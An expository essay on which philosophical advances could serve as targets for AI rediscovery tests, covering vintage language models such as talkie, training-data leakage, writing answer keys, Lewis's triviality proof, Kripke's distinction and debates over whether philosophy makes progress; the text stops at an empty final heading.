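# Which Philosophical Advances Are Settled Enough for AI Rediscovery Tests

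## What a rediscovery test is and what it asks of its targets

A rediscovery test checks whether an AI system trained only on material that predates a past advance can reach that advance unaided. The best-known version comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has asked whether a model with training data ending in 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Such tests are meant to show whether AI systems can produce new ideas or only rework ideas they have read. Past discoveries suit this purpose because the experimenters already know the answer.

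Rediscovery tests are harder to run in philosophy. The target has to be a settled advance, meaning one that people accept for reasons likely to last, and philosophers disagree about how many of those their subject has. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rediscovery test with a philosophical advance as its target.

### The procedure

An experimenter first chooses a target, the past advance that the system is meant to reach, and a cutoff, a date before the target first appeared. No text from after the cutoff should enter the training data. The experimenter then trains a system on the earlier text, or removes the later knowledge from an existing system, and gives it the problem that the advance solved. Finally, a grader compares the output with an answer key, a written statement of the advance that specifies what a correct answer must contain.

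The main difficulty is keeping the answer from the system. The easiest method would be to tell a current model to act as if it were living in, say, 1911. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on historical models as tools for studying the human mind, such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question.

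Disguising the problem works little better. In an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI had to pick which of two candidate theories was the real reinterpretation of the evidence. There were five episodes, three from the history of science and two that the experimenters constructed as controls. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% of the time with every identifier renamed, when guessing would have given 50%. The sample was small (60 trials per condition), but the drop suggests that the model had been recognising the episodes rather than working them out. It still scored 100% on the disguised relativity episode, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever letters are used. A famous thought experiment in philosophy probably has the same weakness, since its structure would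 still be recognisable after the names and props were changed.

A third approach removes knowledge from a model that has already been trained. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a result together with the material that leads to it, then giving the model axioms and tools that were not removed and asking it to derive the result again. An outside checker, such as Lean (a program that verifies formal proofs) or a hidden set of software tests, then decides whether the model has succeeded. Researchers could use this design to test a strong modern model, but it depends on unlearning methods that really erase the target and on an outside checker, which philosophy mostly lacks.

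The remaining option is to train a model from scratch on old text. People in the field call the result a vintage model.

A prompt can give away the answer even to a model that has no trace of it. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models cannot form new explanatory hypotheses, using general relativity as his case. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he grants that a language model could probably derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions. A prompt that supplies the assumptions therefore tests deduction but not the harder step of coming up with them. The prompt should state the problem as people at the time could have stated it, without drawing attention to considerations whose importance became clear only in hindsight. It should also use only words the model can know. In *Introducing talkie*,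 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking a vintage model for an SVG (a modern image format) of a pelican riding a bicycle. The model replied that one "was generated in 1860".

### talkie

The model Willison was questioning is talkie, released in April 2026. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe it as the largest vintage model they know of. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 because that is where the public domain currently ends in the United States. This date is awkward for philosophy because much of the analytic philosophy a tester might want as a target was written decades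 later and is still in copyright. The tester would have to either obtain later training texts or choose a target from long after the model's training text ends.

To measure how much ability talkie loses by training on old text, Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained it on web text. On average, talkie does worse than the twin on standard evaluations. Leaving out questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1930 roughly halves the gap, and the two perform similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad transcription causes part of the remaining gap. In their experiments, a model trained on machine-transcribed old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. More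 modern transcription software makes fewer mistakes but tends to insert modern facts into the text, which would spoil the experiment.

A twin would also be useful in a rediscovery test. Suppose a vintage model fails to reach a philosophical argument, and its twin cannot state the argument either, even though it was probably in the twin's training data. The failure then suggests that the model is too small, and it is only weak evidence about whether the argument could have been reached in 1930.

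The talkie project's closest reported result to a discovery is in programming. Levine and colleagues gave pairs of vintage and modern models a test of short Python problems, with a few example programs in the prompt, and counted how many problems each model solved at least once in a hundred tries. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they are slowly improving with scale. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most striking case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. That may be so, but the examples had already supplied the new idea, a programming language, and the model had only a short step left to take. The scoring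 also wouldn't work for philosophy, because a reader would have to judge which of a hundred arguments is good, rather than run each one to see whether it works.

Some later knowledge also reached talkie through its training text in spite of the cutoff, a problem called leakage. Asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed some of his New Deal laws, with several of the dates wrong. (Levine and colleagues attribute the answer to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in their text and to the 13-billion-parameter model in a caption.) The larger model also gave some details of the Second World War and its aftermath, such as the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from misdated documents or from later introductions and footnotes in old books. The developers had filtered the text for anachronistic runs of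 words, but the filter missed some.

A philosophical leak could well be harder to catch than a political one. A filter that works on wording has a fair chance of catching a page about the United Nations, but a counterexample told in everyday language may contain nothing that marks it as late. Modern editions of classic philosophers also tend to open with an introduction that summarises the later debate. An overall check of the model would not help much either. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well several vintage models predict text from before and after their cutoffs. The base version of talkie needs 1.138 bits per byte for the earlier text and 1.605 for the later, so it predicts the later text less well, as one would hope. An average of this kind would not reveal a leak of three pages, which may be enough to convey a philosophical idea.

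Later knowledge has another way in. A freshly trained language model only continues text, and developers need further training to make it answer questions. Levine and colleagues began this stage with material from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score talkie's replies while it learned to follow instructions, and its average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. Last, they trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically: the 7-billion-parameter version came out of the process "speaking in listicles". They hope to use vintage models as the judges in future. Until then, a careful tester could use the base version and pose the problem as the opening of an essay for it to continue, though that makes for a clumsier test. (Model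 judges bring biases of their own when the subject is philosophy.)

Levine and colleagues planned a larger model, at about the level of GPT-3, for the summer of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared. Their announcement still listed it as a plan in mid-September, and *Time Machine Experiments*, from the same month, counts the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest historical models. Other projects are smaller. TypewriterLM, the subject of *A Language Model from 1913*, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, and TimeCapsuleLLM has 1.2 billion and a cutoff of 1875. Levine and colleagues also mention Ranke-4B and Machina Mirabilis, and *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites the latter as a recent attempt at Hassabis's test. A tester in 2026 therefore has to choose between the systems most capable of philosophy, which were trained on the answers, and weak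 systems that were not.

### Why anyone would want such tests in philosophy

The main argument comes from Lukas Finnveden in *Project ideas* (2024), a list of proposals from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Finnveden points out that researchers can control what an AI system has seen much more easily than what a person has seen. They can therefore hold back questions with known answers and test which ways of training and prompting a system lead it to those answers. Many parts of philosophy have no ground truth, meaning no independently known answer to check against, but Finnveden is optimistic that methods that work where the answers are known will also help where they are not.

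This argument depends on whether success on questions with checkable answers carries over to questions without them. Finnveden's most developed example is forecasting, where we eventually learn who was right, but a method that predicts elections well may be no good at judging whether a moral theory is correct. Settled philosophical advances are more like open philosophical questions, so a method that repeatedly reached those advances from earlier text would deserve more trust on the open questions than one with only a forecasting record. Its success still might not carry over, because the questions philosophers have settled may be unlike the ones they have not.

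There is also a reason to start early, since Finnveden observes that nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will support in many controversies, and that people may find it easier to agree on a method now than after it has contradicted them. In an interview with Forethought, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on decision theory and the nature of philosophy, discussed whether the philosophical competence of AI systems is bound to lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. A good set of rediscovery targets would be one way to measure any such lag.

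### Four demands on a target

An advance must meet four conditions to be used in the test. The experimenters must be able to date it so that they can place the cutoff. Someone must be able to write it down as an answer key, and that key must be correct. The advance must also have been reachable from earlier work, because otherwise a failure to rediscover it would be uninformative.

To date an advance, an experimenter has to find when the idea first circulated, which may be well before it was published. Philosophers share drafts and give talks, sometimes for years, and other people's discussions of an idea can appear in print before the original does. The cutoff has to come before all of this. Some advances developed gradually over many papers and have no single date. An experimenter can put the cutoff before the earliest paper, but then the system has to make all the progress that those papers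 made together.

A key has to be definite enough for two graders to agree on whether an output matches it. Formal proofs are easy to grade because a program can check them. Even in physics the standard can be loose. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* describes a test of whether a system can invent principles "similar to Einstein's original insights", and somebody has to judge the similarity. In philosophy the key is usually a passage of prose, and whoever writes it must decide which parts of the advance are essential. The key has to accept the same point made in other words but reject an answer that merely touches on the topic. A conditional result, such as that certain premises cannot all be true, tends to make a better key than a verdict on the disputed question.

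Whether a target was reachable depends partly on what evidence was available. On The Decoder's account of Zahavy's argument, general relativity is a very hard target in this respect because Newton's physics already fitted the observations extremely well. Astronomers explained the one known anomaly, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, by supposing a hidden planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have gained little by replacing Newton's physics. Philosophical targets may be easier in this respect when they depend on thought experiments, which don't require new observations. Some philosophical advances also rely on technical tools, such as the modern theory of probability or of computation, and missing one of these should hardly count against a model that was never trained on the tools.

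The best evidence that a target was reachable is a precursor, an earlier statement of the idea that was partial or went unnoticed. If someone reached the idea, or nearly reached it, with the older materials, then those materials were sufficient. But the precursor may be in the training data, in which case a system that produces the idea may be repeating it. Hassabis's own example, general relativity, has this problem. Zahavy traces the theory to Einstein's thought that a person in free fall does not feel gravity, but Einstein had published the underlying principle, that acceleration and gravity are equivalent, in 1907. A complete library up to 1911 would contain it, though an English-only one might not, since he wrote in German.

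A tester can search the corpus for known precursors and run the test both with and without them. If the system succeeds only when the precursor is present, it may still have done something valuable by recognizing the importance of a passage that its first readers overlooked. That is a different achievement from finding the idea, and the tester should state in the key which of the two is being tested.

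Philosophy differs from physics on the last requirement. Nobody running Hassabis's test has to worry that general relativity will turn out to be as mistaken as the belief in the planet Vulcan. Measurements of starlight bending around the sun supported the theory a few years after Einstein completed it, and many other observations have done so since. If a system proposes a hidden planet, the grader can mark it wrong and explain why. A philosophical grader often has only the later opinion of philosophers to go on. Suppose a system with no reading after 1960 reaches a conclusion that most philosophers later rejected. It fails according to the answer key, but if those philosophers were wrong, it did better than they did. A match with the key is also open to doubt, because the system may have picked up from its reading the same assumptions that misled the philosophers. Unless there is some reason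 beyond their agreement to think the key is correct, the test measures how well a system predicts the opinions of later philosophers, which is a different skill from getting philosophy right.

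## Kinds of philosophical advance and how firmly each can be settled

An answer key depends more on the opinions of later philosophers for some kinds of advance than for others. An advance can be a problem, a counterexample to a theory, a conditional result, a distinction or a verdict, and one publication can contain several of these. Edmund Gettier's 1963 article on knowledge, for instance, gave two counterexamples to a definition and left philosophers with the problem of finding a better one. A tester who uses such a publication has to decide which part the AI system should reach, because some parts rest on proof and others on little more than agreement.

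### Problems and counterexamples

In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked René Descartes in a letter how a soul that takes up no space could move a body. Her question is still one of the main difficulties for substance dualism, Descartes's view that mind and body are two separate substances. Frances mentions in *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress* that philosophers have known about this difficulty for centuries.

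A system would rediscover this problem if, after reading Descartes, it raised the question and explained why his account makes it hard to answer. The answer key should require the explanation because a system that generated hundreds of questions would eventually raise the right one. Such a key is fairly safe, since philosophers can agree that a question is hard for dualists without agreeing about dualism. But it would be wrong if the problem were spurious, as some are. Frances thinks philosophers rarely answer the questions at the cutting edge of their subject, and that the closest they regularly come is finding that a question was ambiguous or assumed something false. A system that dismissed such a question for the right reasons would have done better than one that posed it, so the key should give credit for both responses.

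A counterexample is a case that a general claim gets wrong. One counterexample is enough to prove a claim about all cases false, but whether the case really is an exception is usually a matter of judgement. Hilary Putnam gave an example in the 1970s. He could not tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms. He then imagined a speaker who is internally identical to him but lives in a community where the two words have swapped meanings. When this speaker says "elm", he means beeches. If that is right, what a person's words and beliefs are about does not depend only on what goes on inside that person's body.

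Frances includes this story in a list of claims that he expects nearly all the relevant experts to accept, but he says only that it seriously challenges the view that our inner workings fix the contents of our beliefs. He doesn't say that experts agree the view is false. The key should claim no more than that. It should also describe the structure of the case (two speakers alike on the inside whose words differ in meaning) and leave out the trees, because a system could make the same point about metals or diseases.

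The system might also find a good counterexample that nobody had in mind, and a fair grader would have to accept it. This is quite likely, because counterexamples are plentiful. Ballantyne's review of William Lycan's 2019 book *On Evidence in Philosophy* quotes Lycan's remark that philosophical analyses, which are definitions meant to fit every possible case, "virtually never work" and are refuted by one counterexample after another. Finding a fault in an analysis is therefore weak evidence of philosophical ability, unless the analysis had stood for a long time and many able people had missed the fault.

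Counterexamples have the advantage that the answer key doesn't need to include a replacement theory. Shan (2022), in *Philosophy doesn't need a concept of progress*, points out that philosophers often celebrate a counterexample as a great success in itself, whereas scientists seldom give much credit for merely challenging an accepted theory.

### Lewis's triviality proof

Conditional results can be settled more firmly, and a short one shows how. The American philosopher David Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities*, considered how probable an "if" sentence is. Suppose someone is about to roll a fair die and says, "If it lands even, it will be a six." Most people would put the chance at one in three, because one of the three even numbers is a six. This is the conditional probability of a six given an even number. In general, the probability of C given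 A is

P(C|A) = P(A and C) / P(A),

which for the die is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. The standard reading of "if" in elementary logic, "either not A or C", gives the wrong number. The die lands odd or on six in four cases out of six, so on that reading the sentence has a probability of 2/3.

It is natural to suppose that the example generalises, and that for any A and C

P(if A then C) = P(C|A).

Ernest Adams and Robert Stalnaker each proposed a version of this equation, Stalnaker in *Probability and Conditionals* (1970). If it were true, we would learn a good deal from it about what "if" means.

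Lewis showed that the equation leads to absurd results when combined with a modest-looking assumption about learning. A probability function assigns a probability to every proposition, and it can represent how confident a person is in each one. When the person learns that B is true, the usual rule is to condition on B, which means replacing each probability P(X) with P(X|B). Lewis assumed that the equation holds for every function in some class, and that conditioning any function in the class on a proposition with positive probability gives another function in the class. The reason for the second assumption is that if the equation holds for all rational people, it should still hold after they learn something.

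The proof has five steps. It applies to any function P in the class, and to any A and C for which "A and C" and "A and not-C" both have positive probability.

1. Either C is true or it isn't, so by the ordinary laws of probability P(if A then C) = P(if A then C | C) × P(C) + P(if A then C | not-C) × P(not-C).
2. P(if A then C | C) is the probability of the conditional after conditioning on C. The resulting function is still in the class, so the equation applies to it and gives P(C | A and C), which is 1.
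3. In the same way, P(if A then C | not-C) equals P(C | A and not-C), which is 0.
4. Putting these values into the first line gives P(if A then C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C).
5. The equation also gives P(if A then C) = P(C|A). Therefore P(C|A) = P(C).

The last line would mean that learning A never changes the probability of C, which is false. If A is "the die lands even" and C is "the die lands on six", then P(C|A) is 1/3 but P(C) is 1/6.

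The same problem arises with any three possible outcomes that exclude one another and have probabilities x, y and z, all above zero. Let A be "the first or the second happens" and C be "the first happens". Then P(C|A) is x/(x + y), while P(C) is x. The two are equal only if x + y = 1, which is impossible because z is above zero. The assumptions can therefore hold together only for probability functions that never allow more than two such outcomes, as with a coin toss. Philosophers call such functions trivial and the proof a triviality result.

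### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the assumptions cannot all be true of any interesting class of functions, but not which of them is false. Philosophers still disagree about that half a century later.

The simplest response is to give up the equation, and Stalnaker himself later withdrew his support for it. Adams and Dorothy Edgington keep the link between "if" and conditional probability but deny that an "if" sentence states something true or false. On their view, being confident that C if A is just being confident of C on the supposition that A. The sentence then has no ordinary probability of being true, so the first step of the proof does not apply to it. Edgington (1986) also set out to prove the negative result from weaker assumptions, which would leave fewer ways to avoid it.

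Other philosophers think that what an "if" sentence expresses depends on what the speaker knows. The sentence may then express one proposition before the speaker learns C and another afterwards, but the second step treats them as the same. *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals* calls this strategy well known but argues that it is an implausible defence of the linguist Angelika Kratzer's theory of "if".

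Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that triviality results give no reason to reject Adams's version of the equation. In his view, the arguments against it rely on too strict a standard for what counts as a requirement of rationality, and Lewis himself later gave up that standard in other contexts.

A tester can leave this disagreement out of the answer key, which would be something like "If 'if A then C' expresses the same proposition throughout, its probability cannot equal P(C|A) for every function in a class closed under conditioning, unless all those functions are trivial." A philosopher on any side of the dispute can accept that, because a proof settles it. A system would rediscover the result by giving any valid proof of it, and a program such as Lean could check the proof once someone had formalized it.

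The most likely mistake would be to make the key too strong. A tester might summarise the result as "Lewis refuted Adams's thesis", but that is a verdict, and Fitelson rejects it. A tester could also leave out a premise. *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals* describes Lewis's proof as using two major assumptions. The proof also needs a third, that "if A then C" expresses the same proposition whatever the speaker knows, and Lewis and others recognised its importance only later. A key written in 1976 might well have omitted it. Lean might not catch the omission, because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the formal premises, which someone has to translate from English.

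Somebody must also have proved the conditional. Frances argues that philosophers agree on a great many "if" claims. In one of his examples, a philosopher rejects virtue ethics but accepts that if consequentialism is false, then virtue ethics is true. (Consequentialism judges acts by their results, and virtue ethics starts from good character.) She accepts this because she thinks the remaining family of theories, based on duties, is false. A defender of duties would disagree. Frances chose such claims partly because they are not true by logic alone. That makes them better evidence that philosophers agree on matters of substance, but less secure as answer keys.

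### Kripke's distinction and "water is H2O"

A distinction can be as important as a theorem without having a proof behind it. The American philosopher and logician Saul Kripke drew one of the best known in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*, by separating two questions that philosophers had often treated as one. The first is whether a truth is a priori, meaning we can know it just by thinking, or a posteriori, meaning we need experience to know it. The second is whether it is contingent, meaning it could have been otherwise, or necessary, meaning it could not.

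Kripke argued that the division between a priori and a posteriori truths doesn't always coincide with the division between necessary and contingent ones. The two can seem to coincide because truths of arithmetic seem to be both a priori and necessary, and the colour of a particular leaf is both a posteriori and contingent. The standard example of a truth that is both a posteriori and necessary is "water is H2O". It is a posteriori because people needed chemistry to find out what water is made of. But if water is in fact H2O, then a liquid made of something else would not be water, however similar it looked and tasted, so the truth is necessary because water could not have failed to be H2O.

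Kripke's argument depends on what he called rigid designators, terms that pick out the same thing in every possible situation in which it exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, since someone else might have invented them. Suppose two rigid terms, a and b, name the same thing. That thing is necessarily identical to itself, and whatever is true of a is true of b, so a is necessarily identical to b. Discovering that they are the same may still take a long investigation.

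This argument contains a small conditional result that hardly anyone disputes: if "water" and "H2O" are both rigid terms for one substance, then water is necessarily H2O. The logician Ruth Barcan published a precursor in 1947, a formal proof about the necessity of identity. A system with a cutoff in the 1960s could have read her proof, and would then only have to work out what it implied for names and chemistry.

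The dispute is about the example, "water is H2O". Some philosophers of chemistry doubt that it is true, because liquid water also contains ions and its molecules form shifting clusters. Followers of the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubt that things have any necessary properties independent of how we describe them. Others accept that the sentence is necessarily true but attribute its necessity to a convention about the word "water". On their view, chemistry tells us only what water is made of. Philosophers also dispute what the word means. The UNC Philosophy Department lists a 2007 paper by Lycan titled *The Meaning of "Water": An Unsolved Problem*.

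Most philosophers accept the more modest claim that whether we can know something without experience is a different question from whether it could have been otherwise, and that it takes an argument to show the two always have the same answer. In *What Philosophers Know*, Gary Gutting also points out that people who reject Kripke's general account of reference and necessity can still use rigid designation to distinguish naming something from describing it. These distinctions are settled by agreement and usefulness rather than proof.

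A good key would therefore define the two questions and require at least one plausible case where their answers differ. The case need not involve water. A system would get credit for saying that the evening star and the morning star are necessarily the same planet, even though astronomers had to discover this. Merely using the words "necessary" and "a posteriori" would earn no credit, because both were in use long before Kripke.

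A single wrong word could ruin such an answer key. In his introduction, Gutting writes that, on the popular view, Kripke proved "there are necessary a priori truths". He presumably meant "a posteriori", because philosophers had accepted necessary a priori truths for centuries. A grader using the printed sentence would pass a system that only stated that two and two must make four.

A more serious worry is that a clear distinction can still mislead people. Frances imagines that dualism is true and that philosophers invent supervenience, a precise concept that helps them state the opposite view, that everything is physical. They might then become content with a false theory because they understand it so well. Distinctions can also become less important to a field, as Shan notes has happened in philosophy of science with the line between theory and observation. A tester can still use such a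 distinction as a target, but reaching it would show less about whether the system can find lasting ideas.

### Verdicts

A verdict answers the disputed question itself, such as that the mind is physical or that we have free will. Verdicts are the easiest kind of advance to state and usually the hardest to defend as correct. Frances remarks that philosophers in 2015 rarely knew the right answers to the questions that had preoccupied philosophers in 1915, so a test with a 1915 cutoff would have few verdicts to use. Verdicts are also hard to score because a system that guesses between two answers is right half the time. The answer key would have to require an argument as well, and the grader would need to know which arguments are good.

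Agreement on a verdict can also collapse. Shan describes how the logical empiricists, who wanted to rebuild philosophy on logic and observation, dominated much of the philosophy of science in the first half of the twentieth century, including the question of how scientific theories change. Critics such as Quine and Thomas Kuhn gradually undermined their approach, and philosophers eventually abandoned it without agreeing on a successor. Later philosophers would have rejected an answer key based on the prevailing view in 1945.

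Graders can misjudge how strong the case for their own view is. Lycan has believed that the mind is physical for his whole adult life, and in the 1980s he wrote a book that dismissed dualism with the usual objections. According to Ballantyne's review, he decided in 2006 to teach a graduate seminar as though he were a committed dualist, and found that he had overrated those objections, though he did not become a dualist. A grader with his earlier confidence would probably have marked down a system that defended dualism well.

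Some verdicts seem to follow from science. In *The Failure of Philosophical Knowledge*, Tőzsér (2023) discusses Ballantyne's argument that anyone who accepts that the Earth moves must accept that there is motion, and so must reject the ancient Greek philosopher Zeno's conclusion that nothing moves. Tőzsér thinks many philosophers would not find this compelling, because astronomy relies on perception, and the reliability of perception needs a philosophical defence. Even if Ballantyne is right, "there is motion" would be a poor target for a rediscovery test, because Zeno's contemporaries could already see things moving and needed an explanation of where his argument went wrong.

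### What Lycan and Gutting count as lasting

Philosophers who have looked for lasting contributions have mostly found counterexamples, distinctions and other modest results. Lycan (2019), in *Permanent Contributions in Philosophy*, concludes that almost no philosophical thesis has ever achieved lasting consensus. He allows one or two exceptions from the ancient Greeks and a few from the analytic philosophers of about 1890 to 1960, but argues that the analytic ones were more empirical than philosophical and almost entirely negative.

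A negative thesis is a claim that some theory is false or that some approach fails. Here it counts as a verdict, but a modest one that a philosopher can often support with a counterexample or a conditional result. Lycan is looking for theses that people can agree are true, so his standard also excludes some useful targets, such as problems and distinctions. His "no" is therefore discouraging mainly for testers who want positive verdicts.

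Gutting is more optimistic, though his examples support a similar conclusion. He begins with three achievements that philosophers often treat as established: Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths about the world, Kripke's work on necessity, and Gettier's counterexamples. He finds no decisive argument in any of these texts for the conclusion usually credited to it. He thinks philosophers instead gained knowledge of distinctions and of where they stop applying. He even credits Quine with improving our understanding of the distinction Quine is famous for refuting. If Gutting is right, a tester who used the popular descriptions of these works as answer keys would be asking for conclusions that Quine, Kripke and Gettier never established.

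Gutting's later cases include David Chalmers's argument that consciousness is not physical because zombies, creatures physically like us but without experience, are possible. They also include Peter van Inwagen's argument that we are not free if the past and the laws of nature determine everything we do. A tester could restate each argument as a conditional result, with every premise written out. Gutting uses them to show how much philosophers' convictions affect their conclusions in these debates, which is a reason to leave the conclusions themselves out of the answer key.

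Gutting also credits philosophers with a kind of knowledge that fits none of the five kinds well. He thinks Quine and Kripke each gave good reasons to take a broad "picture" of the world seriously and develop it, without showing that it was true. That may be a real achievement, but it would make a poor target, since a grader would struggle to tell from a few pages of output whether a new picture would be worth developing for decades.

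### Whether a theorem counts as philosophy

Lewis's proof came well after the period in which Lycan finds his few analytic contributions. One might object that it doesn't belong on such a list anyway, because it is mathematics. (Some philosophers hold more generally that problems stop counting as philosophy once someone solves them.) If that objection is right, conditional results are easy to settle only because they aren't philosophical, and a system that rediscovers one has shown only that it can do mathematics.

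The objection is right about the derivation. Each step uses elementary probability, and a good student could follow it in a few minutes. But the history suggests that the derivation was the easy part. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has discussed an abandoned textbook from 1969 in which Lewis suggested identifying conditional probabilities with the probabilities of conditionals. Stalnaker published his version the following year. Both men knew the mathematics well. Lewis later saw that the equation should still hold after someone learns something new, turned that thought into an assumption about a class of functions, and recognised that the result mattered for theories of "if". That was philosophical work, and it makes the theorem interesting to people who don't care about probability for its own sake. The impossibility theorems of population ethics are similar, since much of the work there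 lay in choosing conditions that people would be reluctant to give up.

A test that supplies the premises leaves this work out, just as a physics test does if it supplies Einstein's assumptions. If the prompt gives both the equation and closure under conditioning and asks what follows, the system only has to do the algebra.

It would be fairer to give the system the equation and the reasons people had for believing it in 1970, and ask whether the equation could be correct. Since the equation was already in print, the system would have roughly what Lewis had. It would have to think of closure itself. The cutoff would need to fall between Stalnaker's paper and the first circulation of Lewis's proof. The proof probably circulated before 1976, because the philosopher Bas van Fraassen was already discussing the result in print that year.

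Grading would also become harder. A program could still check the proof, but a person would have to judge whether the system had given a good reason for assuming closure. The system might also raise a different objection to the equation, perhaps a sound one that Lewis never considered, which the answer key wouldn't cover. An even more open prompt could ask only how probable "if" sentences are, but then the system might never arrive at the equation. A tester could use all three prompts, starting with the most open, and report how much help the system needed before it found the proof.

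## Does philosophy make progress?

Lewis proved a result that nobody appears to have had in 1970. A tester who wants more targets like it needs to know how often philosophers produce lasting results, and philosophers disagree about that.

Very few academic philosophers think philosophy has made no progress. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll, 3.8% said there has been none, 46.6% said a little and 41.7% said a lot. Asked whether there is any philosophical knowledge, 3.6% said none, 32.5% a little and 56.2% a lot. Respondents had to decide for themselves what "a lot" meant, so two people with the same view of the subject's history could have given different answers. The difference between the two sets of answers is also hard to interpret, because fewer people answered the knowledge question (1,110 against 1,775) and someone could think that philosophers know a lot but have known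 most of it since Aristotle.

### Dietrich's case against any progress

Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, defends the minority view. He thinks philosophy is the same now as it was 3,000 years ago, apart from some modern logic and language. His complaint isn't that philosophers fail to change their opponents' minds, because scientists fail at that too. Einstein apparently died believing that quantum mechanics was wrong. But a better scientific theory eventually wins over the next generation, and Dietrich thinks no philosophical theory does. In outline, he argues as follows:

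1. If a field makes progress, the people in it come to agree that some of its theories are true.
2. Once they agree, they teach the theories in updated form and have little need to study the original works.
3. Philosophers still study the original works and fight over what they mean, and no large majority of them regards any philosophical theory as true.
4. Therefore philosophy does not make progress.

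Dietrich supports the third premise with a story in which Aristotle visits a modern university. He faints from shock at the physics and biology lectures, but in the metaphysics and ethics classes he understands the professors and raises his hand to correct them. Similarly, physicists learn relativity without reading Einstein's 1905 papers, while graduate students in philosophy still work through Gottlob Frege and Ludwig Wittgenstein line by line.

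The story depends on which classes Aristotle attends. He would be lost in a modern logic class, and Dietrich admits that Aristotle couldn't have imagined the logics behind today's talk of possible worlds. When critics offer these new concepts as evidence of progress, Dietrich asks where the true theories are. His reply relies on the first premise, that only agreed theories count. By that standard, a proof that certain assumptions conflict would not count as progress, no matter how many philosophers accepted it.

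He has a better answer to people who cite the wrongness of slavery as a philosophical discovery. Activists and political leaders changed people's minds about slavery, he says, and most philosophers came to agree only later. Philosophers still disagree about why it is wrong. This matters for rediscovery tests because a system trained on text up to 1780 that condemned slavery might only be repeating Quaker pamphlets.

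Dietrich also argues that even impressive philosophical victories don't last. Before 1970, many philosophers thought that water and H2O were the same thing but might not have been, a view known as contingent identity. He describes Kripke's attack on this view as a "demolition", but points out that Allan Gibbard was defending it by 1975.

Gibbard, though, revived a verdict, that identity can be contingent. He imagined a statue and a lump of clay that begin and cease to exist at the same moments, and argued that they are one thing although they might have been two. This required him to deny that their names are rigid in Kripke's sense. He didn't dispute Kripke's conditional result about rigid terms, so that result survived. If Dietrich is right about everything, a tester has no philosophical advances to withhold, but his examples mostly count against theories and verdicts rather than conditional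 results like Kripke's.

### Chalmers's narrower claim

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) thinks it is obvious that there has been some progress, but he claims there has not been "large collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions. These include how mind and body are related, whether there is a god and whether we have free will. More formally, a field's big questions are those its members would call big at a given time.

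Convergence on an answer is the increase in agreement on it over a period. Chalmers counts only questions that were big at the start of the period, since questions are often big today because people disagree about them. Convergence is "large" if it matches the convergence in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology on those fields' own big questions over the same period.

He leaves open how to measure agreement but suggests adapting a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha,

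α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is how often pairs of people disagree and Dₑ is how often they would disagree by chance. Suppose a question has two possible answers and pairs would disagree half the time by chance. If philosophers split 60–40, a random pair disagrees with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and α is 1 − 0.48/0.5 = 0.04. At 90–10 it is 0.64. On this simplified version, a move from an even split to 60–40 would barely register, while a move from there to 90–10 would count as substantial convergence.

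Chalmers's argument has two premises:

1. There has not been large collective convergence on the big questions of philosophy.
2. If there has not been large collective convergence on them, there has not been large collective convergence to the truth on them.

The second premise could be false, even though it looks trivial, because "large" is defined by comparison with science. If scientists had converged strongly on falsehoods and philosophers weakly on truths, philosophers would have done better at reaching the truth. Chalmers reasonably thinks this is unlikely.

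There is less evidence for the first premise. In a 2009 survey of 30 philosophical questions, the most popular answer had less than 60% support on 23 of them. This shows how much disagreement there was in 2009, but not whether views had converged over time. Chalmers acknowledges that he would need similar surveys from 1809 and 1909 to measure that.

He also compares two lists of problems. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900, and partly solved seven more. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hilbert was setting tasks for researchers, while Russell was introducing beginners to the philosophical questions that are hardest to settle. Still, better data probably wouldn't reverse the result.

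### What Chalmers's view leaves for a tester

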